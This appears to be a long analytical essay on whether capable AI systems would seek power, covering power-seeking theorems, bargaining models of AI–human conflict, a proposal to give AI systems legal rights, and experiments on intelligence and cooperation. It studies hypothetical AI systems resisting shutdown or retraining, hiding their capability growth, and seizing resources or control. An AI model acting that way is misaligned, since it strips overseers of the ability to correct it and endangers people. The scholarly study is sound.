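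Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. He is right about many drawbacks, but a more intelligent agent is also less likely to fail at what it attempts, whatever it desires. Gallow's reasons for restraint may therefore weaken as an agent with no concern for others becomes more capable, and such an agent would lack the scruples Thorstad appeals to from the start.

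### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to replace such informal arguments with a proof. In a small example of how it works, an agent can step left into a room it can never leave, or right to a junction that leads to three such rooms. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step from then on. The agent is patient, so the extra step through the junction hardly matters.

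We don't know the rewards in the four rooms, so we draw them independently from the same distribution. Stepping left is better only if the single room on the left has the highest reward. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so stepping right is better three times in four.

Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and count how many ways of shuffling it favour each move, so they don't need to assume that rewards are drawn independently. Four different rewards can go into the four rooms in 24 ways, with the highest reward on the left in 6 and on the right in 18. A move is better for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative.

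They define an agent's power in a state *s* as its ability to do well from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. In Thorstad's presentation the formula is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best plan collects from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the single room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

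Turner and colleagues proved that one state has at least as much power as another, for most reward functions, if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of all the other state's futures. They also proved that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be optimal. Suppose the room on the left is the agent's off state. An agent that is off stays off, so this state leads to only one future, and most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

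The mathematics applies to a world with a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and to an agent that follows the best possible plan for collecting that reward. Real systems don't plan perfectly, and they may not be trying to collect the reward. In his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complained that LeCun and Russell should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. He later added a note to the review calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. A reward signal, he now says, mostly works by adjusting the system during training. He didn't retract the theorems, but the note affects how far anyone can apply them, because a result about most reward functions holds for most trained systems only if training gives systems goals in roughly the same proportions.

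### What a count of possible goals can show

Thorstad challenges the counting by imagining that designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-room example, we could replace the single room on the left with nine. The highest reward would then be on the right only three times in twelve, so the probability that the agent avoids the left would fall from 3/4 to 1/4.

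The theorems can't give the odds that a real system will resist shutdown. Their defenders could say that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, and that if it values all nine rooms alike, they count as one and the odds return to 3/4. But this requires knowing something about what the agent values, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge. Russell's argument doesn't depend on these odds, because the robot's goal is known and the coffee won't arrive if the robot is off.

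Thorstad also doubts that shuffled values tell us much about a particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of shuffles that make some crime his favourite option from half to three-quarters, but it does not make him any likelier to commit one.

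The comparison works only if training shapes an AI system's values as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's, and Thorstad's evidence for that is weak. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad suggested this to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to how it will act. The models that Abels and colleagues studied gave even-handed answers to questionnaires but behaved selfishly in games.

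His remaining objection concerns the theorems' definition of "power", which is being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in this sense, and the proof doesn't imply that it must disempower anyone to get it.

Gallow imagines a perfectly rational, superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, giving every complete way the world could go an independent value. He finds that, between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the four-room example. The agent prefers the room on the left to any particular room on the right half the time, but it still steps right three times in four because it can then take the best of the three rooms there.

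Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options or plans several steps ahead. She tends to choose acts that give her more choices later, for the reason just given. In many simple decisions she also tends to keep her present desires, because a future self that shares them will choose as she would. And she slightly favours acts with predictable results. The value of an act with one certain outcome is a single random draw, while the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of two draws, which is less often very high or very low. When Sia chooses among several acts, the best one usually has an unusually high value, so predictable acts win slightly more often. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, Sia chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

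None of these amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. She would refuse only if she had a particular kind of goal, such as fetching coffee.

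A reader of the draft suggested that if Sia could gain lasting control over the world by first acquiring technology and resources, most random desires would lead her to do so early. Gallow replied that more plans may begin that way, but that their results are also less predictable, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader then objected that the question is whether most of the best plans *begin* with a step such as improving technology, which they could do even if any two complete plans were evenly matched. To set both biases aside, the reader described a world with no uncertainty and a constant number of possible actions, where each action changes one feature of the world by 0.01, or by 0.1 once the agent has improved its technology. It is hard to believe that most agents with random desires would turn down the larger effect, although the reader didn't prove it. Gallow's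 results refute the claim that rationality alone favours everything on Bostrom's list, but not the claim that agents would favour those things in a world like ours, where technology and resources make later actions more effective.

### When an interest in power predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim. He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent that can set the chance of rain to either 20% or 80% has more power than one that can only choose between 40% and 60%. Like Gallow, he considers agents with random goals, but he assumes less about how the goals are distributed. He assumes that every outcome has the same chance of being valuable, that no possible set of goals has zero probability, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

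If one option lets an agent do everything another option does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. With some idealisation, these results support the usual claims about survival, information and resources. For example, a living agent can do nothing, just as a dead one does, but it usually has other options too.

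Real choices are seldom like this, because they nearly always close off something. Tarsney proves that without more information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts its choices. His proof compares two abilities. With four possible outcomes, the first ability lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

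| | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that would accept every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that would accept only one outcome wants the best chance of reaching it. We can't tell whether being able to avoid one outcome or being able to reach one gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

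*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. Every agent would want it, because no agent can expect to do better than that. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a useful guide if future systems have a good chance of gaining almost total control. It may be of very little use if they exist among many others of comparable strength, where grabbing power is risky and means giving up other things an agent wants.

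Suppose an agent can either carry on as it is or try to seize control, and outcomes are scored from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If it carries on, its expected score is *u*. If it tries to seize control, it scores 1 with probability *s* and 0 if it fails, so it tries when *s* is greater than *u*. An agent that expects 0.95 from carrying on needs a better than 95% chance of success, while one that expects 0.2 needs only a better than 20% chance. Greater intelligence may raise *s* without changing the agent's goals or its attitude to anyone, so an agent that was harmless because it would have failed can become dangerous. Losses from fighting and gains from trade also affect the comparison.

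### Keeping options open and taking them from others

An agent can increase its own power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other suggestion. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. They would lose that power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, because then one person could be sure of getting anchovies only if the others couldn't prevent it.

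An agent that wants power will want to disempower others to the extent that their aims conflict and neither side defers. Similarly, an agent that wants resources need not take them from others. A company that needs more computers can order new ones or break into a hospital's, and either way it gets the computers it needs. Conflict is unavoidable only when the supply is fixed or the agent wants more than it can make or buy. The pi calculator would want that much, unlike an ordinary delivery robot. Even for the pi calculator, Bostrom allows that the presence of other powerful agents complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands.

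Gallow points out that other agents tend to give an agent more decisions to make, so getting rid of people might leave it with fewer choices. A bias towards having choices therefore doesn't directly imply a bias against humanity.

Resisting shutdown is harder to classify. A robot that guards its off switch leaves its owner's money, health and freedom alone, but it takes away the owner's ability to stop it. That loss may be trivial if the robot is fetching coffee, but if it is doing something harmful, the owner may need the off switch to protect all their other options. This is why Russell regarded Zador's forcefield as part of the problem, even though it did not harm the human.

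### Do capable systems have stable goals?

All these arguments assume an agent that ranks outcomes consistently and sticks to its ranking over time, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. One common defence is that inconsistent agents lose out. For example, if an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, a trader could keep swapping its drinks indefinitely and take a penny each time. According to this defence, training should weed out such agents. Tarsney is sceptical, and Bostrom gives a reason for doubt when he discusses agents whose inconsistent beliefs a clever bookmaker could exploit. If these agents never meet the bookmaker, or refuse to bet, their inconsistency may do them little harm and save them effort.

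Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has the one it abandoned. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but it is less reassuring about what agents will do, because an agent that judges the change by its present goal will still usually reject it.

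Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. A single scale fit the answers of larger and more capable models better, and their preferences were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This supports the assumption that consistency grows with ability, at least for stated choices. It doesn't show that models act on those preferences, and Saponara and colleagues found that the social attitudes they measured shifted with the wording of the prompt. Consistent preferences also needn't be dangerous, although Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above people.

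*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) measured how much of models' error is systematic and how much is random. Error is systematic when a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, and random when its wrong answers vary. The paper calls the random share of the total error *incoherence*. It found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them larger models were more incoherent.

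Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise while the model improves. If systematic error falls from 8 to 1 and random error from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though total error falls from 10 to 2. A rise in incoherence therefore does not show that larger models are generally more erratic. The two studies are also compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still act inconsistently during a long task.

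Seizing power over determined opposition would be a very long task. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That is some reassurance about present systems, but an agent that reliably finishes long tasks is also worth more to its owner. Tarsney notes that developers have a strong commercial reason to build systems that carry out complex plans on their own, because such systems could replace human labour.

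## When does a capable agent gain more from conflict than from trade?

An agent that would probably win a fight may still do better by making a deal, because the other side can offer it part of what it wants and a deal spares both of them the damage. So whether the agent gains more from fighting depends on the available deals as well as on its chance of winning.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when both sides would be better off reaching the same result without fighting. He argued that an explanation must show why the two sides didn't find a settlement they both preferred, not just that a state had something to gain from fighting. The same reasoning applies to an AI system and the people who own the computers it wants.

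### The bargaining range

Two agents, A and B, want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. On average, fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A, so A prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. Fighting is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*.

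If *p* is 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. A split at 0.7 gives A 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it could expect from fighting, and gives B 0.3 instead of 0.2. The width of the range is *a* + *b*, the total loss the two sides avoid by settling.

The result requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Some goals break the second condition. An AI system that needs 80% of the world's computers to finish a calculation, and gets nothing from a smaller share, can't accept 70%. But the two sides could hold a lottery that gives the AI everything with probability 0.7, the same odds it would have in a fight, and avoid the damage. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can usually add money or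 other concessions to a deal.

The calculation also assumes that both agents are self-interested. Such agents can always find a deal under its assumptions, but hostility narrows the range and can eliminate it. If each agent gives the other's payoff a weight of *w*, the range becomes (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*) times as wide, for any *w* between −1 and 1. In the example, its width is 0.2 when *w* is zero and about 0.07 when *w* is −0.5. At *w* = −1 the range disappears, because each agent cares only about its lead over the other and no split can improve both leads.

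### Why rational agents may still fight

One reason is that each side knows things the other doesn't. In one of Fearon's examples, two players can share $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split gives both that much. More generally, the range of acceptable splits disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + *a* + *b*. With costs of 0.1 each, they can still settle if A puts its chances at 70% and B puts its own at 45%, but not if B's estimate rises to 55%.

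They could try to correct this by comparing what they know, but each gets a better deal if the other overestimates its strength, so neither can trust what the other says. Proving its strength may also weaken an agent's position. For example, revealing the software flaw it would exploit gives its opponent a chance to fix the flaw.

Greater intelligence helps with part of this problem. Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two analysts study the same facts and disagree about who would win, at least one has reasoned imperfectly, and better reasoning should bring them closer together. But it won't reveal what each side is hiding, and an agent that is good at detecting bluffs may also be good at bluffing. Dafoe and colleagues list understanding and communication among the abilities agents need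 to cooperate, but warn that some such abilities are closely related to those needed for coercion.

Agents that agree about the odds may still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who will let another car in only if it is going to cross the lane rather than stay in it. The problem is much worse in war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that humans and a powerful AI system couldn't solve it by signing a contract not to attack each other. If the AI broke the contract and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

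Intelligence doesn't make promises binding. An agent that reasons well will notice when it would gain by breaking its word, and its partner will foresee this if it reasons well too. Software might have an advantage over people here because it could let others inspect its code, but this helps only if they can predict its behavior from the code.

Changes in power make promises especially hard to trust. Suppose A, an AI system, and B both want a prize that yields 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a fight keeps it for good. A would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.9 next year, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, it can get at most 1 this year and 0.2 next year, because A will then accept nothing below 0.8. That totals 1.2, which is less than B expects from fighting now, so B attacks.

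A can expect only 0.5 from a fight now, so both would do better if A took 0.6 over the two years and let B have 1.4. But B knows that A will have no reason to honour that deal next year. Fearon therefore blames preventive wars on the inability to make binding promises, not on the growth in power alone. If A's chance of winning rose only from 0.3 to 0.4, B could keep up to 0.7 next year and would have no need to attack. So rapid improvement is dangerous even if the AI's goals never change, because it gives people a reason to shut the system down early and gives the system a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

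The model also treats each side as a single agent that bears its own losses from conflict. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders take the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he considers such wars very important. Salib and Goldstein see a similar problem with AI companies, since a company that shuts down a system with unwanted goals gets the benefit, while everyone else bears much of the risk of retaliation.

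### When one side is much stronger

A prefers fighting to any share below *p* − *a*, so the most B can keep without a fight is 1 − *p* + *a*.

| A's chance of winning (*p*) | A's cost of fighting (*a*) | The most B can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

As A becomes almost certain to win, B's share shrinks to little more than A's cost of fighting. B's own cost of fighting only makes it willing to settle for less. A might therefore take 98% of the prize without attacking, because B would rather hand it over than fight. If B needed 5% to survive, A would accept no settlement that kept B alive.

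Greater intelligence could hurt the weaker side by lowering *a* as well as raising *p*. For instance, an attacker would lose much less by disabling the defenders' computers and leaving their factories intact than by carrying out a bombing campaign.

But *a* is the cost of fighting as a fraction of the prize's value to A, so it also depends on what A wants. If a fight costs $10 million and the prize is worth $1 billion to A, then *a* is 0.01. If the same prize is worth only $20 million to A, *a* is 0.5, and B can keep up to 0.51 of the prize even when A is 99% certain to win. People would therefore be much safer around a powerful agent with little use for their property than around Bostrom's pi calculator.

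### Lost trade and comparative advantage

War also ends any trade between the two sides. If A expects future trade with B to be worth *t*, measured on the same scale as the prize, what A loses by fighting rises from *a* to *a* + *t*. With *p* = 0.99, *a* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.2, B can keep up to 0.22 of the prize instead of 0.02, and nearly all of that share depends on B's value to A as a trading partner.

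People might still have something to sell to a machine that did every job better than they could. The usual argument for this is based on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. Salib and Goldstein explain it with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would charge $300 to spend an hour on Alice's tax return. Alice could do the return herself in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. Hiring Betty leaves her $200 better off, even though Alice is the faster accountant.

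Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI system that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than people do, but controlling repair robots would take computing power away from finding primes. It might therefore have people do the repairs in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. A more capable system would find more primes with the same computing power, so it would give up more primes by diverting any of it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade with humans could become more valuable as AI improves.

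Whether a capable AI gains more from conflict than from trade depends on which resource is scarce. A person's time is limited, but an AI can copy itself, so its limits are more likely to be computer chips or energy. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, and if that is the scarce resource, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do better to take the world's power supply and let people die. They suggest that a very capable system might first remove the shortage, perhaps by inventing a working fusion reactor.

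The theory of comparative advantage is also limited because it only compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides keep what they own. Suppose a person's work is worth 5 a day to an AI system, which pays them 2 and so gains 3. If the AI could earn 10 a day from the land and electricity that person uses, it would gain more by taking them, unless doing so cost more than 7 a day. The theory also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot can do the job for 1 a day, the AI won't pay a person 2, even if that person needs 2 to survive.

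Progress in AI could move these numbers in either direction, so we can't assume that *t* will rise with intelligence. A better system has more valuable things to do with its chips, which makes human help more attractive. But it can also build cheaper robots and find better uses for land and electricity.

### Bees, cleaner fish and merchants

Optimists sometimes compare humanity's future position to that of bees. People could wipe out honeybees but have good reason to look after them, because bees pollinate crops. Salib and Goldstein use the example of cleaner fish, which swim into the mouths of predators and eat the debris on their teeth. A predator could swallow the fish but gains more from letting it clean.

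In both cases the stronger animal has very little to gain by harming the weaker one. A cleaner fish is a small meal, and it eats parasites that the predator is better off without. Bees need nectar, which farmers don't want for themselves, and pollinating every crop by hand would be extremely expensive. Humans, by contrast, occupy land and use large amounts of energy that an advanced AI might want, and it might be good at building machines to replace them. Even bees aren't treated especially well. Beekeepers take their honey and decide where the hives go, and farmers who value pollination still plough up meadows where wild bees nest.

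People can negotiate, which gives them an advantage over bees. Ants could get into narrow pipes, but people can't hire them as pipe inspectors because there is no way to explain the job or agree on a fee. An AI system could do both with a person.

Human history offers some support for the idea that trade protects people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment they also cite, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies could seriously harm each other, so we can't tell from them whether trade would also restrain an agent that had almost nothing to fear from people.

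Portugal's Inquisition is a less encouraging case. According to Salib and Goldstein, inquisitors concentrated on the wealthiest Jewish merchants because they could extort money from them. The persecution damaged Portuguese trade, but the inquisitors kept the confiscated property while the whole country bore the loss. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the right to trade is worth little without secure property and protection from violence.

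### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving advanced AI systems basic private-law rights that companies already have: the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully damages them or their property. The proposal is meant to protect humans, and the argument for it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

At present, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a system that foresees this has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with the payoffs below, listing the AI's first. A human "attack" includes shutting the system down or changing its goals.

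| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything if humans get their way.

A simple right not to be deleted might help prevent conflict, but only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack would give humans 5,000, they could instead make the AI work for them and let it keep 1,500. The AI would prefer this to the 1,000 it gets from fighting, and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, and would keep less than 3,000. They would rather leave the AI alone, and an AI that expected this would attack.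 The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep honouring a right that costs them money.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In the proposal's main model, each enforceable deal is worth 3 to each side, and either side can end the series at any time by attacking. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have taken in a one-sided attack. Neither side can know which deal will be the last. If they did, each would plan to attack just before it. To avoid being attacked first, each would then plan to attack before the previous deal instead, and so on back to the first deal.

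Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, and say that discounting them would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only for extremely patient agents. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than an immediate gain of 5,000. A 0.1% risk before each deal that the whole arrangement will collapse has the same effect. In their model, a successful attacker gets a fixed sum, although a real conqueror could keep earning from the factories and computers it had taken.

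Even when trade is worth more than a one-sided attack, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. If lasting trade is worth *V* to the AI, it should trade only when it thinks the chance that humans will do the same is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). This threshold is about 99.9% when *V* is 5,001, 50% when it is 6,000, and 10% when it is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and humans could exploit them instead. Because humans would give something up by doing this, it would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

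The most obvious objection is that an AI could use its earnings to prepare for a later attack. Salib and Goldstein would combine the rights with duties, such as a ban on buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight, and would fine the AI according to how much a violation helped it gain power. They would also deny it a general right to privacy, so people could judge its strength. Another suggestion is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. In the bargaining model, this would raise *a*, the AI's cost of fighting. If *a* rose from 0.01 to 0.3, people facing an AI with a 99% chance of winning could keep up to 31% instead of 2%, provided the AI believed the system would work.

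None of this would restrain an AI that could win a war with almost no losses and had no use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but say that withholding rights from such a system wouldn't save anyone either. They argue that giving rights to a moderately powerful AI can at worst delay a war that would otherwise be almost certain. But a delay could be disastrous if humans had a reasonable chance of winning the early war and none of winning the later one. If war is certain without rights and humans would lose it half the time, rights make a human defeat less likely as long as the chance of a later, unwinnable war stays below 50%. If the chance of war without rights is only 30%, the chance of the later war has to stay below 15%.

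The case for the proposal is therefore strongest if humans and AI systems start out in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the starting point, including one in which each side would choose peace if it expected the other to.

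## Are more intelligent people and more capable learning algorithms less cooperative?

A self-interested player gains by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so we might expect people who understand the game better to cooperate less. Economists and psychologists have tested this by measuring people's reasoning ability and having them play for money. Computer scientists have done something similar with learning algorithms, giving them larger networks and recording how they act toward one another.

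### People who meet repeatedly

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The result held up under a variety of checks, but universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, so it is only weak evidence that intelligence caused the extra cooperation.

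Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested this more directly in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave university students an abstract reasoning test, and two days later had the higher and lower scorers play a prisoner's dilemma in separate groups. They didn't tell the students how they had formed the groups, and only one or two of the roughly 100 students they asked afterwards mentioned intelligence. The game had these payoffs, with the student's own listed first.

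| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Student defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so pairs played four rounds on average. Each student then got a new partner. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones.

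The higher scorers don't seem to have started with kinder motives. Proto and colleagues asked students afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and higher and lower scorers gave similar answers. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, also raised cooperation, but its effect faded while the effect of intelligence lasted.

The groups differed most in how consistently they kept cooperating. After a round in which both partners had cooperated, students in the lower-scoring groups were more likely to defect in the next. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately but risked leading to mutual defection, which earns 23 points a round less than mutual cooperation. Proto and colleagues compare this to *goal neglect*, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. A few such lapses make partners defect in return, and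 the losses accumulate. If anything, the higher-scoring students were slightly more likely to respond to a defection by defecting themselves.

The researchers represent these lapses with a precision parameter like the one Abels and colleagues used for language models. More precision makes a self-interested player defect more often in a single-round game. But when the partners will probably meet again, cooperating can be the better action even for a player who cares only about points, in which case more precision leads to more cooperation.

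If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter less in games where breaking an agreement brings no quick gain. The researchers tested this with a *stag hunt*, in which two players get 48 each if both hunt a stag, and a player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the other does. Once both are hunting stags, neither can gain even briefly by switching. Both groups soon settled on hunting stags. In another game, where partners did best by taking turns at the larger payoff, the higher scorers found the pattern slightly faster, but both groups kept to it once they found it.

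### When the future matters less

The value of cooperating depends on how long the pair will play and what each expects of the other. Suppose a student thinks the partner will either defect every time, or cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. With the second kind of partner, cooperating for four rounds earns 192, which is 67 more than the 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 earned by defecting throughout. With a constant defector, cooperating in the first round earns 13 less than defecting. Starting with cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting the second kind of partner is above 13/(67 + 13), or about 16%.

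If the chance of another round is only 50%, the pair meets for two rounds on average and the gain from lasting cooperation falls from 67 to 21. The student now needs a chance above 38%, and no chance is high enough if the pair will never meet again.

Proto and colleagues also ran the experiment with a 50% chance of another round. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose. The more intelligent students therefore had no general inclination to cooperate, but cooperated more when the game was likely to last longer.

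### Does the smarter player exploit the other?

Students grouped by score played only with partners of similar ability, so those sessions can't show whether higher scorers exploit lower scorers. Proto and colleagues therefore also ran mixed sessions. Cooperation rose over time among both higher and lower scorers. The higher scorers cooperated more and earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged by the end, which is hard to explain if the higher scorers were exploiting the others.

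When the lower scorers played separately, cooperation was about 14% lower than in the mixed sessions, and they earned roughly 3.5 fewer points a round. The higher scorers did about equally well in both settings. The researchers suggest that the more intelligent students taught the others by punishing defection and reliably returning cooperation.

Players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told them about one another's intelligence, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. The more intelligent players trusted a partner less when they knew the partner was less intelligent. In a coordination game with only slightly unequal payoffs, they tried to force the outcome they liked best. This situation is closer to the one people worry about with capable machines, which would usually know they were dealing with someone less capable.

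### Single encounters

Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, tested the opposite prediction, that more intelligent people cooperate less when players meet only once. They argue that human brains evolved among people who would meet again, so cooperating with an anonymous stranger in a laboratory may be a kind of mistake. More intelligent people should be more likely to notice that the usual consequences are missing, and in the experiment they were more likely to defect. This is one laboratory experiment, but its result fits the payoffs of a one-shot game, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does.

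Results differ in other one-off games. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and colleagues in which one player could send money to a second, who then decided how much to send back. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, so a first player who expected this would send nothing. People with higher test scores sent more. When they played second, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. They may have correctly predicted that most people reward trust, or cared more about fairness. Since nobody could reward them afterwards, the amounts they returned suggest that self-interest wasn't their only motive.

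Higher intelligence also appears to go with prosocial behaviour outside the laboratory. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) used Swedish registers covering 1.2 million people and found that those with higher cognitive test scores were more likely to give to charity, vote and own an eco-friendly car. The associations remained when the researchers compared twins with each other, which removes much of the influence of upbringing. But these behaviours are indirect measures of concern for others, since people also vote to advance their own interests and buy cars for many reasons unrelated to the environment.

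### Are people selfish only when they stop to think?

If thinking longer about a choice made people more selfish, that might suggest that more capable reasoning works against cooperation. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies in which people who decided faster were more cooperative. Rand later developed the *social heuristics hypothesis*, which holds that intuition favours whatever usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and cheats face consequences. On this view, deliberation lets people notice that cheats don't face those consequences in a one-off laboratory game.

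In one of the ten studies, strangers played a four-player public goods game, and the researchers made some decide quickly and others wait. Counting everyone, including those who ignored the time limit, people under time pressure contributed 8.6 percentage points more. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of this experiment, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. In those runs, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 points less, which is practically no difference.

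Excluding people who ignored the time limits, as the original study did, produces a difference of 10.37 points in the replication. But this removes 65.9% of the people under time pressure, who answered too late, and only 7.5% of the others, who answered too soon. Suppose half of all people are quick and give 80% of their money, the other half are slow and give 60%, and time pressure affects nobody. People with and without time pressure would both give 70% on average. Dropping the slow people from the time-pressure group alone would raise its average to 80%, creating a false 10-point effect. The *Registered Replication Report* concludes that its results are consistent with this kind of selection and with no effect of time pressure.

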